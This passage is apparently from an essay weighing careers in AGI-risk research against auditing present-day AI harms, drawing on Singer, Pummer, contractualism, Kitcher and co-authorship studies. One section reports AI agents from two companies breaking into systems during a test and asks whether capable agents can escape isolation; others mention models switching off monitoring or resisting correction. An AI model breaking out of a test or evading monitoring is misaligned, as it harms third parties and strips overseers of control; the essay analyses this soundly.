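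Singer concludes that people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, which is a much stronger criticism of Hanna's old colleagues than of her. His principle has two versions. The milder one requires people to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. If Hanna's research has a fair chance of preventing deaths, giving it up would be a significant sacrifice, so the milder version does not require her to join Joseph's office or him to join hers. The stronger version could require one of them to move, because it excuses people only if they would have to sacrifice something of comparable importance. Under that version, Hanna should probably become an auditor if her research would save 0.8 lives in expectation, while Joseph should probably stop being an auditor if the figure is 820.

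### Doing more good at the same cost

Pummer demands less of people than Singer does. He accepts that people may often refuse to help when helping requires a great sacrifice. In his main example, two runaway trains are heading towards people stuck on the tracks, one towards a single stranger and the other towards a hundred. You can stop either train by putting your arm in front of it, but you will lose the arm. Pummer thinks you may keep your arm or give it up to save the hundred, but you may not give it up to save the one, because you could have saved a hundred with the same sacrifice.

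Pummer bases this on a principle he calls Avoid Gratuitous Worseness. Under this principle, all else being equal, it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative that requires no more sacrifice from you. This conflicts with a common belief that if it is up to you whether to give, it is also up to you where. Pummer has put that belief to at least 300 people and estimates that about half found it plausible.

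Pummer counts damage to a person's projects, and to the causes she cares about, as a sacrifice on her part. Someone devoted to fighting blindness may therefore give to a blindness charity even if another charity would do slightly more good. The philosopher Jeff McMahan pointed out that this seems to excuse a philanthropist who gives her fortune to dogs because she is fonder of them than of people. Pummer replies with a variant of the trains case in which saving the hundred means losing an arm and getting a mild sore throat. It still seems wrong to save the one, so a slight preference for a cause is a poor excuse for doing much less good.

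Suppose that joining Joseph's office would have cost Hanna exactly as much as her move into research did. Over thirty years there she might spare 600 families a false accusation. If she judges that sparing twenty families is as good as saving one life, her audits would be worth 30 lives. The comparison then comes out like this, with invented figures throughout:

| Expected lives saved by her AGI research | Compared with 30 from audits | What Pummer's principle implies |
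|---|---|---|
| 820 | 27 times better | Becoming an auditor would be wrong |
| 30 | Equal | Either career is permissible |
| 0.8 | 38 times worse | Doing the research would be wrong |

Nobody can say with confidence which row is right. The answer also depends on how many accusations count as much as one death, and people have no agreed way to decide that. Pummer allows for cases like this, in which no option is best and there is only an "upper set" of options that are roughly equal or that nobody can rank. On present evidence, both careers probably belong in that set. The principle is more useful to Hanna when she chooses between research projects in her own field. If she would enjoy two projects equally and one looks ten times as valuable, she has no good excuse for choosing the other.

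Joe Horton described an odd side effect in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). Suppose you could sacrifice your arms to save two children, or make the same sacrifice to save only one of them. It seems permissible to save neither and wrong to save only one, so it seems to follow that someone who won't save both should save neither. By the same reasoning, if Hanna has picked the less valuable of two helpful careers, she would have done better to stay at the payments company, which neither her critics nor her defenders want to say.

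Horton's solution is that a person who is willing to make the sacrifice can no longer use it as an excuse, so she must save both. This would give critics the reason they need to blame Hanna and not her old colleagues, since she has accepted the sacrifice of a helpful career and they haven't. It would apply equally to Joseph, though, and whether either of them is to blame under it depends on the figures in the table.

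Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, objects that on Horton's solution, nobody who made a sacrifice for others would have gone beyond their duty, and scrooges would be required to do less than generous people. He prefers to say that saving one child is wrong, but that if you are not going to save both, you are permitted to save one. A critic could use the same idea to say that Hanna chose the worse of the two careers without wishing that she had stayed in payments. *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?* (2018) questions whether people have this kind of conditional obligation.

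### Victims with names

Unlike Hanna, Joseph can name some of the people he helps. Many people feel that this difference matters morally, and contractualism is one attempt to explain why. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it is justifiable to every person it affects. Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time and never adds them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death.

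That is simple when the results are certain. For risky choices, the philosopher Johann Frick proposes measuring each complaint by what the person could expect before anyone knows how things will turn out. Korbinian Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the proposal with Frick's own example. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
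- The second gives every child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- The third saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names are known.

About a thousand children can be expected to die with the second vaccine, and exactly a thousand with the third. Frick nevertheless ranks the second vaccine above the first, and the first above the third. If the doctors choose the second, they can tell each child's parents that they chose what was best for that child. They couldn't say this to the parents of the thousand children they know would die with the third.

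Suppose again that a false accusation is a twentieth as bad as death. A family that has already lost its payments then has a complaint worth 1/20 of a life. If all 10,000 AGI safety workers together cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, each living person has a complaint worth only 1/1,000 of a life if those workers do something else. Contractualists don't add up the complaints of all 8.2 billion people. They compare the family's complaint with each person's, and the family's is fifty times stronger. This may be the best philosophical argument for Joseph's work.

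This covers only part of Joseph's work, however. When he checks an algorithm before the welfare office uses it, the families he protects are statistical too. If the algorithm would wrongly accuse one claimant in a hundred, each claimant's complaint is worth 1/100 × 1/20, or 1/2,000 of a life, half as much as the complaint of each person the safety workers protect. (Comparing one auditor with one safety researcher would favour Joseph again, because his effort is spread over far fewer people.) So Frick's view favours helping families appeal over preventing false accusations, which seems the wrong priority.

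Rüger objects to the view for a similar reason. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and will either shoot and kill the one in the weakest box or moderately and permanently injure the other 25. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has slightly better prospects if the villain fires the fatal shot. With full health at 10, death at 0 and life with the injuries at 9.5, the fatal shot gives each of them an expected 9.62, against 9.52 for the injuries. Someone who holds Frick's view would therefore let the villain kill whoever is in the weakest box. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the glass is transparent, and I think he is right. Someone who loses her home because of a false accusation is just as badly off even if nobody could have named her a year earlier.

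Other contractualists have tried to give present victims some priority without basing it on whether we can name them. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) makes priority depend on whether we know that a complaint will belong to an actual person. We can be nearly certain that a badly designed algorithm will falsely accuse somebody next year, even if we don't know whom, but nobody knows whether anyone will ever die in an AGI catastrophe. The paper is not about AI, but on its account Joseph's preventive work could have priority after all. Jussi Suikkanen takes a middle position and counts both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with.

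Doctors have faced a similar choice over HIV drugs, which can treat people who are already ill or prevent new infections. Ruth Macklin and Ethan Cowan (2012) side with existing patients in *Given Resource Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler had argued that all lives have equal worth, so there is no moral basis for favouring patients we can identify. Frick disputes this in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*. But a clinic that gives a patient's pills to someone healthy takes away a treatment the patient was relying on, whereas claimants weren't relying on Hanna. The comparison would fit better if she had been one of Joseph's auditors and had left in the middle of a case.

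Hanna can also answer that a catastrophe killing everyone would kill Joseph's claimants too, so each of them has a claim to protection from it. They might still prefer to get their payments back first. A mother who can't pay her rent gains something from a 0.1-point cut in her risk of death, but it won't stop her eviction this month.

### The worse off and the wronged

Joseph's families have less than most people in their country, and many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Prioritarians give such benefits extra weight however well off other people are, while egalitarians object to the gap between people. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve defend the egalitarian side in *Equality versus Priority* (2018), arguing that it better respects the difference between one person's life and another's. Either view gives Hanna a reason to value €1,000 for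 a family in debt more than €1,000 for herself.

It is harder to say how much this changes the comparison between the careers. If sparing a poor family an accusation counts double, the 30 lives in the earlier example become 60. That is still far below 820, and 30 was already far above 0.8. A catastrophe would also kill the world's poorest people, and a child who dies at six has had less of a life than almost any adult claimant. If helping the worst off were the main consideration, Joseph might have to leave his work too, because children at risk of malaria in a poor country may be even worse off than a family in a rich country that wrongly loses a benefit.

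A better argument for Joseph's work is that the families he helps have been wronged. A government that falsely accuses a mother of fraud, refuses to explain the accusation and takes her money treats her unjustly, whereas a flood that destroys her house is a misfortune. She can demand that the government stop and put things right as a matter of justice, not charity. The government also acts in the name of its citizens, including Hanna. Pummer deliberately leaves out such considerations and assumes that the reasons to give come from doing good, so his argument does not show that a citizen may weigh an injustice by her own state as if it were a misfortune.

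In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls wrote that people have a duty to support just institutions and to help create them where they don't exist, at least if they can do so without sacrificing too much. Hanna can meet much of that duty without changing jobs. She can vote against the minister responsible, give money to a legal aid fund or sign the petition. It would take a further argument to show that she has a duty to spend her working life on one injustice among the hundreds that her government and others commit.

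People in Hanna's field can also appeal to justice. If a company builds a system that its own staff think has a 10% chance of killing everyone, it exposes billions of people to that danger without their consent. Many would call that an injustice even if the system turned out to be harmless, just as driving drunk past a school is wrong even if the driver hits nobody. This reply depends on the risk being real, so someone who thinks AGI risk is a fantasy will see no victims on Hanna's side. The victims Joseph is concerned about exist whatever one thinks of AGI risk, which is a real advantage for his side of the argument, though it doesn't settle how much a person should do for them.

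### People who build or sell the system

People who cause a harm have much less freedom to leave it to others than people who could help but did not cause it. An engineer who released an image tool without checking whether it would undress real people can't answer the victims by saying that he now works on AGI risk. He had a duty not to release it unchecked, and he now has a duty to help repair the harm, for example by getting the pictures taken down. Good intentions don't cancel the duty to repair, just as a manufacturer who sells a faulty pram in good faith still has to recall it.

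Compensation is a difficulty for Frick's way of judging risk. A company could say that its chatbot was a good bet beforehand for every user, including the one it later harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) argues that, for this reason, judging risks only by people's prospects beforehand fails to explain why the victims of useful but risky activities should be compensated. They plainly should be, so whether an activity was a good bet can't be all that matters.

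Suppose Hanna now takes her research to a company that sells a chatbot whose safeguards for suicidal users weaken in long conversations. She did not design the safeguards and works on a different floor. Does joining the company give her a duty to those users?

The best argument that Hanna has a responsibility to address the chatbot's present-day harms comes from Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000). He holds that people are accountable for what a group does when they knowingly take part in its common project, even if the group would have done the same without them. Subscriptions to the chatbot pay Hanna's salary. Her research makes models more obedient and so easier to sell, and a respected safety team reassures regulators and customers. She may also be able to look at conversations that no outside auditor will see, and she could simply ask for evidence that Joseph could spend a year trying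 to get.

Hanna's best defence is that a large company should divide its duties among its staff, as it divides its work. The company has a duty to repair the harm, and it can hire specialists in suicide prevention who would do that far better than she would. If every safety researcher had to work on every harm the company caused, nobody would be left to study how to control its next model. The company owes that work too, because a company that imposes a risk on everyone has a duty to reduce it. On this view, Hanna is carrying out one of the company's duties while her colleagues carry out others.

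I find this defence of Hanna's research convincing only if the company has a competent team working on the chatbot. If it has dissolved that team, she can no longer appeal to a division of labour. In either case, she owes users more than an outsider does. She should report any failure she sees, help to fix it if she has knowledge that nobody else has, and refuse to call a product safe when she believes it isn't. A manager who approves the product's release owes them even more, because the harm can't happen without his signature.

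The duty not to harm also applies to AGI risk, which is a problem for Hanna if her employer is racing to build a dangerous system. She can't justify working there just by claiming that she does more good than harm overall, since a surgeon who saves ten patients may not operate drunk on the eleventh. But if she only studies how to control the system and does nothing to make it more powerful, she is more like a safety inspector at a badly run chemical plant. An inspector who can shut a valve has a good reason to stay, but one whose reports go unread while her name appears in the plant's advertising should seriously consider leaving. Joseph could end up in a similar position if the welfare office paid for his audits, ignored them and told parliament that independent experts had checked the algorithm.

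### Neglect in its three senses

Not working on the claimants' problem is the easiest of the three kinds of neglect to defend. Kant's latitude permits it outright, Scheffler's prerogative usually permits it, and Singer and Pummer would condemn it only if audits clearly did more good than her research. She loses this defence if she helped to build the algorithm or made the families a promise.

Not caring about the claimants is harder to excuse. People may choose how to help, but that doesn't make it acceptable to think that other people's troubles don't matter, and caring takes so little effort that a demanding career is no excuse. Hanna could read Joseph's reports, as she does, and vote with them in mind. If she shrugged at a family losing its home because it was only one family, she would be making a moral mistake even if she had chosen the best possible job.

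Causing other people to ignore the claimants is the hardest to defend, and disparaging those who work for them does this directly. A safety researcher who tells students that audits are a waste of talent may deprive claimants of an auditor. She can't argue that helping would have been too great a burden, because she only had to keep quiet. The case for studying AGI also wouldn't be any stronger if Joseph's work were trivial. She may still disagree with him in public. If she thinks a foundation's next grant would do more good in her field, she can say so and show her estimates, and Joseph can then show the foundation his.

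## Who should work on what, and how far the two fields share work

If Hanna may work in either field, she still has to decide where she would be more useful. People's skills differ, so good advice for her could be bad advice for someone who agrees with her about every fact.

### Comparative advantage

Clara, another invented person, is a civil-rights lawyer. She would do 10 units of good a year on present-day harms or 4 on AGI risk. Hanna, an engineer, would do 3 on present-day harms or 9 on AGI risk.

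| Who works on what | Clara | Hanna | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on present-day harms | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Both on AGI risk | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Clara on AGI risk, Hanna on present-day harms | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Clara on present-day harms, Hanna on AGI risk | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The last row is clearly best, and people can accept it without agreeing exactly on how much each problem matters. Let *w* be the value of a unit of work on AGI risk, measured in units of work on present-day harms. Hanna should work on AGI risk if 9 × *w* is more than 3, which means *w* is above a third. Clara should stay with present-day harms if 4 × *w* is less than 10, which means *w* is below 2.5. People who put *w* anywhere between a third and 2.5 would therefore agree on what each woman should do.

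That range is narrow compared with the disagreement about AGI risk, where estimates of what one career achieves can differ a thousandfold. If *w* is 10, Clara should retrain to draft rules for AI laboratories, even though she would be mediocre at it. If *w* is 0.1, Hanna should join Joseph. So skill determines the choice only for people who think one more worker would do roughly as much good in either field.

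Someone's comparative advantage can also lie in the job she is worse at. Suppose Hanna has a law degree too and would do 12 units on present-day harms, more than Clara and more than her own 9 on AGI risk. If each field has one vacancy, she should still take the one in AGI risk. The pair then does 10 + 9 = 19 units, against 12 + 4 = 16 if they swapped, because Clara does 6 fewer units on AGI risk than on present-day harms and Hanna only 3 fewer. But if the audit office could hire both of them, they would do 22 units there. The argument therefore holds only if posts are scarce or returns fall as more people join.

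Nobody gets figures like these before starting a job. Personal fit, career advisers' term for how well a particular person would do in a particular role, depends on temperament as well as training. If Hanna lies awake over the letters from claimants that Joseph showed her, her 9 may really be a 5. She would learn more about her own figures from a three-month placement in each field than from another year of reading about extinction.

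### Who would do the job otherwise

In the table, Hanna gets credit for everything she does at work, including what somebody else would have done in her place. MacAskill (2014) argues in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* that people choosing a career should subtract that part. He compares working for a charity with taking a well-paid job and giving much of the pay away. One of his arguments is that a charity can usually find another good applicant, whereas the next person in the well-paid job would probably keep the money. MacAskill admits that this way of thinking is "consequentialist in flavour", but holds that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference.

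Suppose the next-best applicant for the research post would do 8 units, so Hanna would add only 1 by taking it. If nobody else would take the audit post, she would add all 3 of her units there, so the ranking reverses and she should join Joseph.

This calculation stops too early, as Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out. The applicant whom Hanna beats doesn't vanish. She takes another job, which displaces somebody else, and so on down a chain. Suppose the field has three posts:

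- Without Hanna, the runner-up does 8 units in the first post, a third researcher does 6 in the second, and the last post stays empty. The total is 14.
- With Hanna, she does 9 in the first post, the runner-up does 7 in the second and the third researcher does 5 in the last. The total is 21.

Hanna now adds 7 units instead of 1, and research beats auditing again. But if there is no third post and the last researcher goes to work for a bank, the totals are 14 and 16, and she adds 2. The answer therefore depends on what the last person in the chain does. A chain is more likely to end with someone filling an empty post in a field where skilled people are scarce, and funders say AI safety is such a field. She should follow the chain in Joseph's field too, since someone else might have applied for the audit post by the spring.

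80,000 Hours, which had promoted the replaceability argument, later played it down. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that nobody should conclude from the argument that a job has little impact without a much more detailed analysis, like the one the organisation had done for doctors. It suggests asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. It adds that someone with a good personal fit is probably hard to replace. That is plausible for unusual jobs, but less so for jobs where hundreds apply and the best five applicants are nearly equal.

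A moral objection is that replaceability excuses too much. An engineer who trains a dangerous model can say that a colleague would have trained it anyway. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, a more zealous man will take it. Williams thought that a theory on which George should obviously accept leaves out his integrity, because it treats his deepest convictions as just one more consideration to weigh. The objection matters little for Hanna or Joseph, whose jobs harm nobody, and more for a safety researcher deciding whether to join a company that she thinks is endangering the world.

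### Why everyone shouldn't choose the leading problem

A research community can also do badly even when each member makes a sensible choice. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher imagined scientists who all want to find the structure of an important molecule and can use either of two methods. If each scientist picks the method more likely to work, they all pick the same one. The last few to join add almost nothing, and nobody tries the other method.

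In this example, 20 researchers choose between methods A and B. The figures are invented, and the methods succeed or fail independently.

| Researchers on A and B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| 15 and 5 | 60% | 20% | 68% |
| 10 and 10 | 55% | 25% | 66% |

Method A is better in every row, yet the community does best with five people on B. Kitcher noticed that ambition can produce this split. If all 20 researchers work on A and are equally likely to make the discovery, each has about a 3% chance of getting the credit. A researcher who moves to B alone might have a 6% chance. Others follow until there are 15 on A and five on B, when everyone's chance is 4% and nobody gains by moving. So researchers who want prizes may divide themselves between the methods better than researchers who care only about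 the truth.

Kitcher's model doesn't fit Hanna and Joseph exactly, because it describes two methods of reaching one goal, while Hanna and Joseph have different goals. If Hanna's colleagues prevent a catastrophe, Joseph's work will still need doing. When goals differ, the reason to spread people across fields is that each additional person adds less as a field fills up. The model fits better within each field. If an AI catastrophe could come either from a sudden takeover or from many smaller failures that weaken society, people who want to prevent it should not all study takeovers.

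Kitcher's scientists also benefit from each other's success because they hear about it. When someone finds the molecule's structure by method B, the people working on method A can use the result immediately. So whether AI safety and AI ethics divide their labour usefully depends partly on whether either field uses the other's findings.

### What the co-authorship figures show

Roytburg and Miller's finding that few collaborations cross between the fields depends on how they sorted the papers. They started with 102,329 papers, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one group. If people in two groups of similar size paired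 up at random, roughly half of the pairs would be inside one group.

The 83.1% is hard to interpret because 51% of those authors matched keywords from both lists, and Roytburg and Miller class them as mixed. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed inside the group. These figures combine to exactly 83.1% if every collaboration joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, with no mixed category. The paper doesn't explain how it treated the mixed authors. If it left them out, the 83.1% omits half the core researchers, including those most likely to connect the fields. If it put each of them in the nearer group, someone with five safety papers and four ethics papers counts as a safety researcher.

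The 51% doesn't prove that half the researchers work in both fields, though. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single paper about explaining a model's decisions could get its author classified as mixed.

Other results in the paper are also less stark than its summary. A chain of at most five co-authorships links 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher. Assigning the field labels at random would give 21.5%, so the fields are further apart than chance would predict. But such a chain links only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers are, on average, slightly more closely linked to safety researchers than to each other. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9%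 when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of that dependence comes from how co-authorship networks are generally structured.

People can of course learn from papers they didn't help to write. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the papers themselves discuss. They collected 3,555, of which 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from peer-reviewed safety research and the websites of 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. They distinguish four ways in which a paper can deal with the other field:

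| Mode | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Tries to discredit the other field | 32 |
| Disengagement | Does not deal with the other field's arguments | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Sets both fields' concerns side by side without working through the tensions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discusses disagreements and looks for shared problems | 59 |

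(They could not obtain the full text of the other 19.) Open hostility is rare, at under 1% of papers, and 26 of the 32 hostile papers came from the ethics side. Anyone who knows the two fields from their 2023 quarrel would expect far more, but that quarrel took place mostly in open letters, newspapers and social media, which the study doesn't cover.

The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but they measured something much weaker. They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They counted a paper as disengaged if it scored below 3 on both. An engineer who writes about making an image classifier cope with blurred photographs has no reason to bring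 up AI ethics, so leaving it out is not a refusal. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness of this kind, and none of the bridging or confrontational papers do.

A language model can read thousands of papers by the same rules, which few human teams could do, so it is a reasonable way to find out how often papers discuss a subject. It can't tell why an author left a subject out, what she reads or whom she talks to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. Their initial agreement with it was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they looked at the model's reasons and sometimes changed their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Only 100 of these papers were a random sample of those the model had called disengaged.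 Even if the model made no mistakes in that sample, it could have misclassified up to about 3% of the other papers it called disengaged. That would be about 100 papers, a lot compared with the 163 that the study finally placed outside that category.

A more worrying result is that three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that a forced merger could dilute lines of research that are better pursued independently, which is close to Kitcher's point. But separate work benefits both fields only if somebody carries results between them, and these figures suggest that little of this happens.

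### Work that serves both aims

The two fields have subjects in common, even though they exchange little work. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety from a search that closed in November 2023. The most common of eight kinds of risk was noise and outliers, such as a system that fails because some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes research on AI systems that resist correction or rewrite their own code. The search terms included "robust", a word engineers apply to almost anything reliable, so the review probably makes AI safety look more ordinary than it does to Hanna. Still, much AI safety research would help a hospital or a welfare office now.

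Auditing is the clearest example of work that serves both aims. Both fields would benefit if auditors had a legal right to the access they need to a system, its records and the people who run it. Joseph would use that access to compare error rates in past decisions. Hanna would use it to see how a model behaves in a situation that hasn't arisen yet, such as one where it could switch off its own monitoring. Both also need to know what a test result proves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this shared need is the largest opportunity for cooperation, since researchers on each side complain that tests don't measure what their designers claim.

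Interpretability research tries to work out how a model arrives at its output. A claimant needs a reason she can challenge, for instance that the model counted one late payment twice. Hanna wants to know whether the reasoning a model displays is what drives its behaviour, and she may not mind if only specialists can follow the answer. Roytburg and Miller suggest using the safety field's interpretability tools in the audits that the ethics field calls for. That could work well for a complicated model, but it wouldn't help a family whose welfare office keeps a simple points system secret, because the obstacle there is legal.

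Incident reporting serves both aims if the rules cover both kinds of incident. Joseph wants offices to report ordinary errors that hurt individuals, while Hanna wants companies to report near misses. A law can easily cover only one of these. California's SB 53, for example, places no requirements on a welfare office that uses a crude algorithm.

Liability law also helps the two fields unequally. Making companies pay for the harm they cause gives them a reason to prevent it and compensates the victims. But a company can't pay more than it has, so one with $10bn in assets faces the same maximum loss whether it causes $10bn of damage or $10tn. After an extinction, nobody would be alive to bring a claim. Liability is therefore a strong tool against sexual deepfakes and a weaker one against catastrophe, unless courts or insurers make companies pay for the risk before anything goes wrong.

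A safeguard for one aim sometimes damages the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research finding that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a language model against marginalised groups. They also describe a dispute over releasing models for anyone to download and modify. People worried about misuse want developers to withhold the most dangerous models, while people worried about corporate power want more models released so that a few companies don't control the technology. Goodwill between the fields wouldn't remove that conflict, but researchers could at least measure how much protection each restriction provides and who loses by it.

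### The break-ins by AI agents

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that came to light in July 2026 fall within both fields. Hanna's colleagues see them as evidence that people can lose control of AI systems. Joseph's colleagues are more likely to see a company that ran a dangerous test carelessly and left another company to deal with the results. They would dislike the phrase "rogue agents" because, as Gebru and her co-authors argued in 2023, such language shifts the blame from builders to machines.

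Both descriptions can be true, and they lead to many of the same demands. Companies should keep full records of such tests, tell the victims quickly and let in investigators they don't pay. Hanna would read the records to find out why the agents attacked and whether a supervisor could have noticed in time. Joseph would look for the manager who approved the test and anyone who had warned that the safeguards were weak.

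They might disagree about how to prevent a repeat. If the cause was a badly isolated test, ordinary security rules and large fines could be enough. If capable agents can get out of most tests, companies need methods of control that don't exist yet, and a fine won't produce them. Investigators could get some evidence about this by repairing the isolation and rerunning the test. Few researchers are ready to study the problem from the perspectives of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only six of the papers that deal seriously with the other field are about how groups of AI systems can fail together.

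Joseph's families would gain little from any of this, because learning to contain a company's AI agents doesn't fix a benefits algorithm with a faulty threshold. Cases that concern both fields can justify shared rules, but auditors are still needed.

### A safety researcher who resigned over weapons

Alex Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years and left on 9 June 2026. His own account of why he left differs from the one in Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, which attributes his departure to concerns similar to Jacob Coxon's and would make him another researcher who resigned for fear of extinction.

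In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that his campaign began in January, when officers of the US Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. The campaign grew into an attempt to stop Google from supplying AI to the Pentagon on terms that allowed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page proposal for stricter terms and got about 250 colleagues to sign a petition. Google signed a deal anyway, and he felt he could no longer work there. He had already wondered whether he could do better safety work elsewhere, but he says he would probably have stayed a few more months without the deal.

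Turner says that the deal put no restrictions on these uses, and OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, repeats this. But The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that the contract describes the system as not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, though it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Antena 3's Romanian-language *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that Google told reporters it still opposed both uses without appropriate human oversight. So Turner's complaint is really that nothing in the contract binds the Pentagon, and the reports support him on that.

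Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care about losing a few people it could hardly replace, so he focused on Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but he stayed at Google after the deal. A threat to leave works only if the person is hard to replace and willing to go, and Turner could offer only his own willingness to leave.

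Turner also argues that the deal increases existential risk. To catch a model that is deceiving its users, trained people need to read the reasoning it writes out as it works. Turner expects the military to run Google's model on an isolated network, where Google can't do this and nobody else has the training. That last part is his inference, and Google hasn't confirmed it. If he is right, a contract that critics oppose because it might get people killed next year also weakens the kind of supervision that Hanna studies.

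The case is less encouraging about institutions meant to join the two fields. Roytburg and Miller place some hope in the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Turner says he asked its leaders at their February conference to take a position on the Pentagon's demands, and that they promised to poll the members but never did. This is only Turner's account, but bringing both kinds of researcher to the same conference is clearly easier than getting them to act together against a government. In a shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, because people with good intentions don't reliably stand firm. Joseph has been asking for much the same things.

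People can oppose such a contract without sharing Turner's interest in AI safety. For *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, who had joined the company to work on electricity grids and resigned in October over its military work for the United States and Israel. Turner agrees that nobody has to speak out on every issue, but he thinks people who have made a public pledge have to keep it. Hanna can sign a colleague's petition in five minutes without giving up her research.
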